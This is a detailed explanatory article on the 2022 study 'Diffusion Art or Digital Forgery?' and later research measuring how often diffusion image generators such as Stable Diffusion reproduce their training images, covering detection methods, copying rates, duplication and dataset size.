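# "Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?": the 2022 study of copied training images in diffusion models

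## What the paper asked and how it detects copies

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* asks whether AI image generators reproduce pictures from their training data, and how often. Gowthami Somepalli, Vasu Singla, Micah Goldblum, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein posted the paper in December 2022 and published a revised version in 2023 at CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences. Somepalli and Singla were doctoral students in Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, where Geiping also worked, and Goldblum was at New York University. Somepalli's CV lists a job building image generators at Adobe Firefly, starting in 2025.

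The generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise that engineers add to images during training. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. In a text-to-image model, a written prompt guides each step.

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model of this kind, trained on images from LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images. Its developers trained version 1.4, the version studied, on more than 2 billion LAION images and then on 600 million that a filter had selected for visual quality. Nobody can check that many images by hand, so the origin and ownership of most of them are unknown. The study was possible because the data are public, which lets outsiders search them for the original of a suspicious output.

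A model can memorize an image without ever generating it in ordinary use, because each prompt and random patch of starting noise lead to only one of an enormous number of possible pictures. The network may still retain enough about the image for an outsider to work out that it was in the training set (a "membership inference" attack), or even to reconstruct it by a deliberate procedure ("model inversion"). Somepalli and colleagues studied only generated images, so a low rate of copying in their results is compatible with a good deal of memorization inside the model.

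Researchers had already looked for copying in GANs, an older family of image generators. Some compared outputs with training images pixel by pixel, which misses copies such as a sofa that reappears in a different living room. Others tested whether a whole batch of outputs was closer to the training data than it should be, which cannot identify individual copies. "Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" aimed for a detector that could flag individual images, even when only part of the picture was copied.

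### What counts as a copy

Somepalli and colleagues call copying "replication" and define it informally. A generated image contains replication if an object in its foreground or background appears identically in a training image. They disregard small differences like those produced by data augmentation, the flips, crops and colour shifts that engineers routinely apply to training images.

They chose objects because intellectual property disputes are likely to be about objects, and they ignored small differences because flipping or tinting a copy typically would not make it easier to defend against a copyright claim. They left style out of the definition because judgements of style are highly subjective, copying a style does not usually count as infringement, and many images, such as unfiltered snapshots, have no well-defined style to copy.

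The authors apply their definition less strictly than the word "identically" suggests. The paper's first figure includes cases of what they call "reconstructive memory", in which the generated object is recognisably the training object although the pixels differ. They also concede that the boundary is subjective, because how close a match must be depends on the observer and on how varied that kind of image is. Two photographs of bananas on a white table will look alike even if neither derives from the other, while a close match between two crowded street scenes is much harder to attribute to chance. The authors therefore set no cut-off in the definition and left readers to judge the examples according to "their role and stake in the process of generative AI". The paper's best-known statistic, that about 1.88% of its Stable Diffusion images closely matched a training image, comes from a similarity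 score and not from people applying the definition to each image.

### From image to similarity score

The detector uses a feature extractor, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Similar images should get similar vectors. The extractor processes the generated image and every training image in the searched set, though the training vectors need computing only once. The detector then takes the inner product of the generated image's vector with each training vector, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If every vector has length 1, identical vectors score 1 and orthogonal vectors, which have nothing in common, score 0. The training image with the highest score is the closest match, and its score is called the top-1 similarity. Every generated image has a closest match, whether or not it is a copy, so someone must also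 choose how high the score has to be to count as a copy.

An inner product of whole-image vectors measures overall resemblance, and that causes trouble with partial copies. The authors imagine a generated image with a car taken from one training image and a tree taken from another, unrelated one. A good detector should place the generated image very near both sources. Distances between vectors, however, obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct road:

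$$d(\text{car}, \text{tree}) \le d(\text{generated}, \text{car}) + d(\text{generated}, \text{tree})$$

If both distances on the right are tiny, the distance on the left must be tiny too. The detector would then have to rate the car picture and the tree picture as near-copies, even though they share nothing.

Combining unrelated sources limits how similar a generated image can be to all of them at once. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the similarity, so two sources with similarity 0 are about 1.41 apart. The generated image must be at least half that distance from one of them, so its similarity to that source is at most 0.75. The limit falls as the image borrows from more sources. An image assembled from four mutually unrelated sources must score 0.5 or lower against at least one of them, however exact each piece is.

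The authors' remedy is a score they call split-product. It cuts each feature vector into chunks, takes the inner product of each pair of corresponding chunks, and keeps only the highest:

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \max_k \, \langle a_k, b_k \rangle$$

A vision transformer is a type of network that divides a picture into small squares and keeps a separate vector, or token, for each. Each token serves as one chunk, so the score reflects the best-matching square instead of the whole picture.

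A simple example with two chunks of length 1 shows the difference. Suppose the generated image is (c, t), with the car in the first chunk and the tree in the second. The car's source is (c, x) and the tree's source is (y, t), where x and y represent the rest of each source image. Assume that any two different letters are orthogonal.

| Pair compared | Averaged inner product | Split-product |
|---|---|---|
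| Generated (c, t) and car image (c, x) | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| Generated (c, t) and tree image (y, t) | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| Car image (c, x) and tree image (y, t) | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 |

Averaging gives each partial copy a score of 0.5. Split-product gives both a full score while still rating the two sources as dissimilar to each other, which is possible because it does not obey the triangle inequality.

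However, the formula compares only corresponding chunks, the first with the first and the second with the second. Suppose the model had copied the same car and tree but swapped their places, giving (t, c). Against the car image (c, x), the detector would compare t with c and c with x, and return 0 even though the car is an exact copy. Real networks are less sensitive to position than this toy example, because each token in a transformer also carries some information about the rest of the picture, but the formula still doesn't search for objects that have moved. Keeping only the maximum can also cause false positives, because a single matching chunk is enough for a high score, and that chunk could be a patch of blank sky.

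In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) modified the 2022 method. They divide each image into a four-by-four grid, compare every square of the generated image with every square of the reference image regardless of position, and report the share of squares that match. To test this score, they made pairs of images with a known amount of shared content. Pairs with 50% overlap scored 0.51 on average, and pairs with 25% overlap scored 0.27. Scores from SSCD, the extractor that Somepalli and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion, varied more at both levels. The test somewhat favours the new score, which counts matching patches, because the pairs were made by pasting in patches.

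### The benchmark of ten extractors

The detection method depends on the feature extractor, and in 2022 there was no labelled collection of partial copies to help choose one. Somepalli and colleagues assembled ten test sets, five from existing collections of real photographs and five they made themselves, and ran ten extractors on them.

The synthetic sets contain copies whose source is known. For IN-Cutmix, the authors pasted a random square from one photograph in ImageNet, a standard research collection of labelled photographs, into another. For a second set, they kept one square of a photograph, masked the other 80% and had a diffusion model fill in new surroundings. Vision transformers process images in squares, which might give them an unfair advantage on square copies, so for a third set, IN-Dif-Diagonal, the authors kept a triangular half of the photograph and filled in the other half.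 The last two sets, MSCOCO Segmix and VOC Segmix, are the hardest. The authors cut out an object or a background along its outline, altered it with flips, blur and colour changes, and pasted it into an unrelated picture. They also resized and moved the foreground objects.

The real sets cover landmarks in Oxford and Paris, toys and products in different settings, a general mix of subjects, and bird species. These sets use a looser definition of a match, so two photographs of the same building count even though neither is a copy of the other.

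The measure is mean average precision, or mAP. For each query, the extractor ranks all candidate images by similarity to it. Each correct match gets a score, the fraction of results up to and including it that are correct, and the average of these scores is the query's average precision. If the correct matches are in first and fourth place, the scores are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries, times 100.

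| Extractor | Paris landmarks | Bird species | MSCOCO Segmix | IN-Cutmix | IN-Dif-Diagonal | Average rank, all ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with split-product | 45.43 | 5.76 | 46.42 | 93.53 | 98.92 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 72.07 | 15.49 | 24.51 | 74.79 | 40.74 | 4.1 |
| SSCD | 45.75 | 2.00 | 67.04 | 89.78 | 99.91 | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 68.92 | 8.60 | 20.37 | 59.50 | 47.54 | 5.4 |

DINO, Swin and CLIP are all transformers. DINO learned from images without labels, Swin learned to classify labelled photographs, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. The top three are practically tied by average rank, and the researchers kept all three for the next stage.

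The tie comes from averaging over two different tasks. On the five synthetic sets, the published scores give an average rank of 1.2 for SSCD, 1.8 for DINO and 6.8 for Swin. On the five real sets, Swin leads with 1.4 and SSCD falls to 7.2. The clearest example is SSCD's low score of 2.00 on birds, where a correct match is another bird of the same species. A copy detector should treat two such photographs as different. The synthetic sets are therefore the better guide to replication as the paper defines it, and SSCD ranks best on them.

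It is harder to tell from these numbers how well split-product handles moved objects. DINO with split-product scored highest on IN-Cutmix, where the pasted square is placed at random, so a change of position alone does not make it fail. It scored about 20 points below SSCD on the Segmix sets, but those combine movement with resizing, blur and colour changes, any of which could explain the gap. The main table also has no score for DINO with an ordinary inner product, so it is unclear how much, if anything, split-product contributed to DINO's results.

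### Why the authors used SSCD on Stable Diffusion

For the Stable Diffusion measurement, "Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" used SSCD with a plain inner product instead of split-product. The conference version gives speed as the reason, since the search covered 12 million training images. An SSCD vector of the type used has 512 numbers. A DINO transformer of the size used, at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, produces 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, nearly 300 times as much to store and compare. The December 2022 version does not mention speed. It reports instead that SSCD and DINO often flagged the same generated images, with DINO finding a wider range of matches that agreed less closely in their pixels.

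Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues introduced SSCD in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They built it at Meta to help moderators recognise altered re-uploads of images they had already reviewed. The network learns to give nearly the same vector to edited versions of a picture, with blur, rotation, pasted text or emoji. Another part of the training objective pushes the vectors of different pictures apart and spreads them evenly, so that a given score means roughly the same thing from one image to the next. This consistency matters for Stable Diffusion, where the question is whether a copy exists at all. The ten-extractor benchmark did not test it, because mAP measures only the order of the results.

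The choice brings back the car-and-tree problem, since SSCD describes a whole image with a single vector. Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that such a descriptor has trouble finding copies that fill only a small region. They included some composite pictures in training to reduce this weakness, and the Segmix scores suggest that this helped. They also warn that SSCD may wrongly report two separate photographs of the same landmark as copies.

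SSCD was built to detect edited copies, and it may not recognise a diffusion model's copies, which differ from their originals in other ways. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (2024), using pairs of real images and Stable Diffusion 1.5 outputs. Ten trained labellers graded 40,000 pairs from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication), and the researchers held back 4,000 of them for testing. SSCD's scores had a correlation of only 29.1% with the human grades. The best general-purpose model they tried, GPT-4V, reached 47.3%, and an extractor they trained on the graded pairs reached 56.3%. This is good evidence that SSCD measures the degree of replication poorly. It is weaker evidence that SSCD misses the near-exact copies at the top of the scale, which made up about 7% of the pairs, because SSCD's training pushes everything short of a copy towards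 a low score, which blurs the differences between the lower grades.

Researchers have kept using SSCD anyway. *Broken Memories* (2026), a study of how to detect and reduce memorization, adopts it explicitly to follow earlier work. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) found that SSCD often picks a very plausible closest match but scores the runners-up nearly as high, which makes it hard to set a cut-off. *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids a fixed cut-off by counting an output as a copy only if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. That rule would work badly on LAION, which contains multiple copies of many images, because the second nearest image would often be another copy of the nearest.

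## How often Stable Diffusion copied

To measure copying in Stable Diffusion, Somepalli and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random from LAION Aesthetics v2 6+, a subset of 12 million LAION images filtered for visual quality. They drew with replacement, but only about three repeats are likely in a sample of this size. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one image from each caption and kept all the results instead of picking out interesting ones. They used 50 steps of noise removal and a guidance scale of 7.5, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. They published the prompts but did not fix the random starting noise, so nobody can regenerate the exact images.

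The researchers then used SSCD to find each generated image's closest match among the 12 million training images. About 170 generated images (1.88%) had a similarity above 0.5 to their closest match. The researchers looked at these images and saw "a significant amount of copying", but they report no test of the 0.5 cut-off on labelled copies.

The paper gives no margin of error, a habit that Majhi and Bagchi (2026) criticise across the whole field in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, a statistical study of memorization tests. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% interval is easy to work out:

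$$0.0188 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0188 \times 0.9812}{9000}} \approx 0.0188 \pm 0.0028$$

The interval for the copying rate is roughly 1.6% to 2.2%. It accounts for random variation in the captions and starting noise, but not for copies that the search missed or images that scored high without being copies.

### What the model copied

Some matches reproduce most of a training image. For the caption "Hill Country Castle by R Del Angel", the closest training image was an advertisement for a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan. The generated image had the same object and background but a different painting. Other matches reproduce only part of a training image. A caption about the model Rosie Huntington-Whiteley at a 2015 Oscar party produced a new figure in front of a backdrop from a photograph of the 2017 party.

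Certain phrases seemed to trigger copying in the 170 images, and the researchers tested two of them with their own prompts. When they added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to unrelated prompts, about 20% of the results contained one particular sofa from LAION. They also shortened a prompt for Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* until only "A painting of a Wave" was left, and every result still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's.

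The researchers also tested 20 prompts that each gave the title of an artwork and its artist. The model often reproduced well-known paintings, with varying accuracy, but sometimes kept only the style. These handwritten prompts show what can trigger copying, but their results are not included in the 1.88%.

"Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" also reports that no generated image matched its own source image, meaning the image whose caption was used as the prompt. However, the source image and the image it did match can still be closely related. In one published example, their captions are the same headline about the video game *The Long Dark*. In another, both captions name Van Gogh's painting of a café terrace.

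The result still matters for test design, because comparing each output only with its own source image would have revealed no copying. Majhi and Bagchi ran into this problem with Stable Diffusion 2. They used prompts already known to trigger copying, but when they compared the generated images with the images that matched those captions, they could not confirm any as memorized. However, 1,184 of the 1,576 generated images copied some other image on their list.

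### Whether 1.88% is an underestimate

Somepalli and colleagues say their results "systematically underestimate" copying because they searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, and because SSCD cannot recognise every copy. They show one copy that the search could not have found, a version of Munch's *The Scream*. The original was in the 600 million images used for the later stages of training, but not in the 12 million they searched.

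Searching only 0.6% of the training data lowers the measured rate, but it is hard to say by how much. Scaling up in proportion would give a rate above 300%, which is impossible. The search probably caught much more than 0.6% of the copies, because the 12 million images were not a random sample of the training data. The model saw them in its final rounds of training, the prompts came from them, and many have duplicates.

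*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) reports that standard similarity measures overlook partial copying, in which a generated image blends parts of two or three training images, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. Seventy volunteers compared generated images with possible sources, and their answers generally supported the researchers' judgement of which images contained copied elements.

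False matches, by contrast, raise the count of copies. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* does not report how many of the 170 images were real copies, so the precision of the 0.5 cut-off is unknown. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues show several SSCD matches that they consider wrong. Some pairs share only a simple texture or a similar style, and others are animated images. They suggest that SSCD struggles with such pictures because it was trained mostly on real photographs, but they do not say how common these errors are.

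Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem when they removed near-duplicates from *MONET*, a public dataset of 103.8 million captioned images. SSCD gave a score of 0.92 to two bar charts that used the same template but showed unrelated data, and 0.91 to two quotation images with the same portrait but different text. Both scores are far above 0.5, and also above the 0.75 cut-off that Aubin and colleagues used. SSCD's developers recommend 0.75 because about 90% of the pairs above it in their tests were real copies. Below it, Aubin and colleagues mostly found pictures that were related but visibly different.

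Some matches between 0.5 and 0.75 in the 2022 study may still have been true. Aubin and colleagues used a different trained version of SSCD, whose scores may not mean the same thing, and they were looking for duplicates of whole images. Images of two different living rooms with the same sofa aren't duplicates in that sense, but they count as replication under the 2022 definition. The quotation images would arguably count too, since the portrait is identical.

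Other researchers have set the cut-off higher. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), a study of artificial embryo images, raised it to 0.85 because real embryos look so alike. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses 0.7 for Stable Diffusion. LAION contains nearly every kind of picture, so a single cut-off of 0.5 is bound to be stricter for some subjects than others.

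Majhi and Bagchi come closest to measuring false matches at 0.5. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2,365 captions whose images the model had not memorized, and compared each result with the caption's original image. Only one scored above 0.5. This is reassuring, but each generated image had only one chance of an accidental match, compared with 12 million in the 2022 study. A better control, which the 2022 paper lacks, would run the full search on pictures that cannot be copies, such as photographs taken after LAION was collected, and count how many score above 0.5.

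Prompting with LAION captions may also have raised the rate, because they sometimes contain phrases that the model strongly associates with particular training images. "Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" acknowledged this, but pointed out that experienced users also rely on stock phrases, such as "35mm" or an artist's name, and that there is no standard sample of typical prompts. Somepalli and colleagues were more direct in the follow-up, writing that prompting with LAION captions "amplifies the rate of replication for scientific purposes".

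Yarkoni and colleagues identified product names, such as "area rug", that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy pictures from online shops. These names appeared in 818 of 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion users, about one in 2,200, and in about one in 560 prompts from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. When the researchers tried 35 of the shortest prompts containing these names on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 15 led to copying. This suggests that such prompts are rare in ordinary use but quite likely to cause copying. The researchers counted only the product names they had found, so these figures don't give an overall rate of copying.

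The claim that 1.88% is an underestimate is plausible for the 9,000 images themselves. It is true if the search missed more copies than it wrongly flagged. Suppose that half of the 170 matches were false. The true rate would still be 1.88% if the search had also missed 85 real copies, less than 1% of the images. It could easily have missed more than that, because so much of the training data went unsearched, but nobody has counted the missed copies. The claim is much weaker for ordinary use, because the LAION captions may have inflated the rate.

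### Other measurements

In the follow-up, Somepalli and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary use by generating images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 100,000 prompts written by users. They compared the results with about 400 million training images, and about 1.2% of the generated images scored above 0.5. In one match they show, a user had asked for a "flower made of fire", and the closest training image was a painting of orchids.

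With 100,000 images, the sampling error is less than 0.1 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the drop from 1.88% to 1.2%. The drop cannot be credited to the prompts alone, because the model and the search set changed too. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had removed at least some duplicates from its training data, which probably lowered the rate. The search set was more than 30 times larger, which would tend to raise the rate by adding both real copies and false matches. The follow-up describes the 2022 result as "0.5-2%" without explaining where the lower number comes from.

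Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) set a much stricter standard in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which other researchers usually cite under the name of another of its authors, Nicholas Carlini. They wanted to know whether an attacker could recover nearly identical training images. Their measure is the typical difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

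$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of values in each image. They counted a training image as extracted if the distance was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

The researchers picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates because they expected these to be the easiest to extract. They used each image's caption to generate 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 175 million in all. A model composing something new should give varied results, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were almost the same. They compared those pictures with the training images and found 94 training images that met the distance test, and another 13 that looked like near-copies to a human reviewer. That makes 107, although the paper gives the total as 109.

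"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" repeated the procedure on Imagen, a Google model that was not public, with the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set, and extracted 23. The paper describes this as a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 350,000 images tested on Stable Diffusion included far less duplicated ones. Better support comes from a separate test on images that were unusual for their dataset, which extracted 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion.

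| Study | Model | Prompts | Images per prompt | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues, 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 LAION captions | 1 | SSCD above 0.5, 12 million images searched | About 170 generated images |
| Somepalli and colleagues, follow-up | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 user prompts | 1 | SSCD above 0.5, about 400 million images searched | About 1,200 generated images |
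| Nasr and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | 500 | Nearly identical to a training image | 109 training images, as reported |
| Nasr and colleagues | Imagen | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images | 500 | Nearly identical to a training image | 23 training images |

These results cannot be ranked by how much copying they found, because they measure different things. Nasr and colleagues recovered training images for about 0.03% of their Stable Diffusion captions, while the 1.88% in the 2022 study is the share of generated images that resemble something in the training data. A reused background is enough for a match in the 2022 study, but Nasr and colleagues required the whole image to be nearly identical. On the other hand, they chose the images most likely to be copied and tried each caption 500 times, which would tend to raise their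 percentage.

The number of tries matters because copying can be intermittent. If a phrase produces the same sofa 20% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once is 20% with one image and about 67% with five. Yarkoni and colleagues nevertheless list the 109 and the 170 in the same column of a table, next to 67 of their own results, which are repeated shop layouts rather than training images or generated images.

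The difference between the two studies is that Somepalli and colleagues accepted partial copies, whereas Nasr and colleagues required almost the whole image to match. Nasr and colleagues also misleadingly describe the 2022 paper as mainly about "style copying". Its definition of copying excludes style, although it discusses style in its tests with famous paintings.

Many copies fall between those two standards. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training image but changes one fixed area. A typical example is a furniture advertisement with a different carpet. Online shops publish many pictures that vary in this way. The 2022 example in which only the painting changed appears to be a template verbatim too. To detect such copies, Webster found the likely original, masked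 the area that varied, and compared the remaining pixels.

Webster tested captions that seemed especially likely to cause copying. In Stable Diffusion 1, Webster found 71 exact copies of the caption's own image, 37 exact copies of another image and 45 template copies. In Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, Webster's table lists 4 exact copies and 21 template copies, although the text says there were no exact copies. Removing duplicates therefore seems to prevent template copies less well than exact copies, probably because the process does not detect two versions of an advertisement as duplicates.

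### Newer models

The known rates are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Imagen, all from 2022, not for the image generators of 2025 and 2026. The best evidence on later models comes from Yarkoni and colleagues, who tried their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, all released in 2024. They still found copied templates, though fewer than in older models. For example, the prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" in Midjourney 6.1 gave images that closely resembled a real shop photograph.

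The researchers give no copying rate for the newer models, which they tested with phrases that had already produced copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Phrases chosen for the newer models might uncover more copying, or copying of a different kind.

Researchers who study memorization still mostly work with older models. *Broken Memories* uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, from November 2026, uses version 1.4. Both start from prompts already known to trigger copying, which is sensible for testing a defence but cannot show how often copying happens in general. Copying is also harder to measure in newer commercial models, because companies such as Midjourney do not disclose their training images.

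## Experiments on dataset size, duplicates and captions

The Stable Diffusion results show that the model copies training images, but not why it does, because outsiders could not retrain it on different data. To study the causes, Somepalli and colleagues compared smaller models, which generate images without a prompt, trained on datasets of different sizes.

### Faces and flowers

The researchers trained one face model on 300 portraits from Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity photographs, and another on 3,000. They also downloaded a model already trained on 30,000. For flowers, they trained three models, on 100, 1,083 and 8,189 photographs from the Oxford Flowers collection. They then generated 10,000 images with each face model and 5,000 with each flower model, and looked for each image's closest match in the training set.

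Portraits tend to look alike, so a high similarity score does not prove copying. To set a baseline, the researchers took random training images and found the closest match for each among the other training images. Each random image is much like a new photograph from the same source, so the baseline shows how close a match to expect without copying.

Most faces generated by the model trained on 300 portraits were extremely similar to a training image. With 3,000 portraits, the similarity scores fell sharply and obvious copies became infrequent. With 30,000, the scores largely overlapped with the baseline. The published examples come from each model's 20 highest-scoring images, and even these show faces that are similar but not identical for the largest training set. The flower models followed the same trend.

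Readers can calculate the number of training steps from the training settings in the supplement. The batch size is the number of images used in each step.

| Training set | Batch size | Passes through the set | Steps | Steps per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 faces | 4 | 4,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 faces | 20 | 4,000 | 600,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 faces | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
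| 100 flowers | 5 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 1,083 flowers | 20 | 2,000 | About 108,000 | About 100 |
| 8,189 flowers | 32 | 1,000 | About 256,000 | About 31 |

Both small face models trained on each of their images 4,000 times, so fewer repetitions cannot explain why the 3,000-image model copied less. But its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, was ten times higher. That may account for part of the difference, as *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) cites evidence that higher learning rates reduce memorization.

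The 30,000-image model provides weaker evidence because other people trained it and the supplement does not give its settings. In their 2023 follow-up, Somepalli and colleagues wrote that copying vanished at about this size "even when the number of epochs is kept constant" (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The published settings support the claim of a constant number of epochs only for the two smaller face models.

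The flower experiments have problems too. The full set got half as many training passes as the smaller ones, and the subset of 1,083 photographs came from only five classes, so variety changed along with size. According to the main text, all the models trained for at least 300,000 steps, but the flower settings imply between 40,000 and 256,000.

### Why more data delays copying

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied dataset size with much tighter controls. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from Celeb-A and checked for copies throughout training. The models began to produce good faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, after a number of steps that grew in proportion to the number of training images, *n*:

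$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n$$

With 1,000 images, copying would start after about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 images, after about 3 million. A developer can get good images without copies by stopping training after the model produces good images but before copying starts. A larger training set widens this window.

Larger training sets might delay copying because each image comes up less often when every step uses a fixed number of images. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues also trained models that used every image in every step. After the same number of steps, all these models had used each image equally often, but larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size.

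Their explanation is that a network first learns broad patterns shared by many faces, and learns the fine detail that identifies individual training images much later. More images make that detail more irregular and slower to learn. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, the model lacks the capacity to memorize the set however long it trains.

In the 2022 experiments, the larger training sets got less training for their size, with 1,000 steps per image for the 300 portraits but only 200 for the 3,000. The 3,000-image model might have copied much more if its training had continued. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained models on Celeb-A until 98% of the output was memorized with 1,000 images, and 29.2% with 10,000.

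The 2022 finding still holds as practical advice, since developers usually stop training once the images look good, and at that point a larger training set makes copying less likely. But it does not establish how many images are enough to prevent copying. The factor of 300 does not apply to other models either, because Bonnaire and colleagues used small networks and a simple training algorithm. In their tests on artificial data, models trained with Adam, the algorithm most developers use, reached both stages in far fewer steps.

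### The ImageNet test

Somepalli and colleagues also tested a ready-made model trained on ImageNet. It has the same basic design as Stable Diffusion but takes a category, such as "peacock", instead of a written prompt. They generated 1,000 images for each of 100 randomly chosen categories and found no significant copying. No similarity score exceeded 0.65. They also looked through the high-scoring images in every category and found some very close resemblances but no exact copies.

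Theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas had the highest scores. Categories whose training photographs resembled each other more tended to have higher maximum scores, with a correlation of 0.6. This suggests that the close matches came from a lack of variety in those categories.

A score of 0.65 is treated as harmless here, while a score above 0.5 flagged an image as a likely copy in the Stable Diffusion test, probably because the scores come from different feature extractors, which don't share a scale. The Stable Diffusion scores come from SSCD. The caption for the ImageNet example matches lists DINO with split-product, which keeps only the best-matching part of two images. Two pictures of curtains could score highly on that measure because of one similar fold.

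However, the plot that shows the 0.65 maximum does not name an extractor. If those scores did come from SSCD, they would be evidence against the 0.5 cut-off, because the researchers looked at images that scored above 0.5 and judged that they were not copies.

### Duplicated images

Stable Diffusion copied more than the ImageNet model despite having over 2 billion training images, which is unexpected if more data reduces copying. Somepalli and colleagues thought model size and training method were unlikely to explain the difference, because the two models are similar in both. They suspected a combination of text conditioning, very uneven repetition of images in the training data, and enough training steps to overfit some of those images.

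The researchers counted duplicates in LAION Aesthetics v2 6+, treating two images as duplicates if their SSCD score was above 0.95. A random image from the dataset had 11.6 duplicates on average. The closest match to a typical generated image had 3.1, but matches with a similarity above 0.5 had 34.1.

The researchers found it surprising that typical matches had fewer copies than random images. Their sampling probably explains part of this, because a random draw is more likely to pick an image with many copies. If 99 images appear once and one appears 100 times, the average is about 2 copies per distinct image, but an image drawn at random from the 199 files has about 51 copies on average. Searching for the closest match does not favour repeated images in this way.

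The fairer comparison is therefore between close matches and typical matches, 34.1 against 3.1, which makes the link between duplication and copying look stronger. But the 34.1 may come from very few images. The researchers generated 1,000 images for this test, and at the overall rate of 1.88%, only about 19 would have had a close match.

Somepalli and colleagues nevertheless argued that duplication could not fully explain the copying. Their small models had copied from training sets that were unlikely to contain duplicates. They also argued that duplicating every image 1,000 times should make no difference if the number of training steps stays the same, because each image would still come up just as often.

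The mathematics of an ideal denoiser supports this argument. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, describe a model that fits its training data perfectly. Given a noisy image *x*, it returns a weighted average of the training images. If image *i* has *m* copies, its weight is:

$$w_i = \frac{m_i\,e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

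Here σ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all distinct training images. When little noise remains, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, so a perfect denoiser reproduces its training data. Extra copies of one image increase its weight. If every image has 1,000 copies, the factor of 1,000 cancels out, so duplication changes the weights only when some images have more copies than others.

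López Amado and colleagues then tested duplication in a real model. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and repeated 64 of them between 2 and 800 times. Of 50,000 generated images, 16,605 (about a third) were copies of a repeated photograph, although the repeated photographs made up about a fifth of the training data.

They also measured how firmly the model retained each photograph by repeatedly applying the denoiser to it, without adding new noise, and finding the highest noise setting at which the photograph survived. This setting was typically between 1.04 and 1.43 for photographs with at least 8 copies, compared with 0.14 for those that appeared once. In a control model trained without duplicates, the same 64 photographs scored between 0.12 and 0.27, so the effect came from repetition rather than the photographs themselves. Increasing the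 number of copies from 8 to 800 raised the score by only 38%.

In a separate test with 10,000 photographs, the researchers added extra images to the training set, with 1 to 32 copies of each. These images started to appear in the output only at about 8 copies. The model had still memorized some images with fewer copies, especially coloured handwritten digits that looked nothing like the other training images.

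These experiments support the suspicion raised in the 2022 study about uneven repetition of training images. They also qualify a claim in the 2023 follow-up that copying often does not happen in models without text conditioning, because duplication alone caused extensive copying on CIFAR-10, which has no captions.

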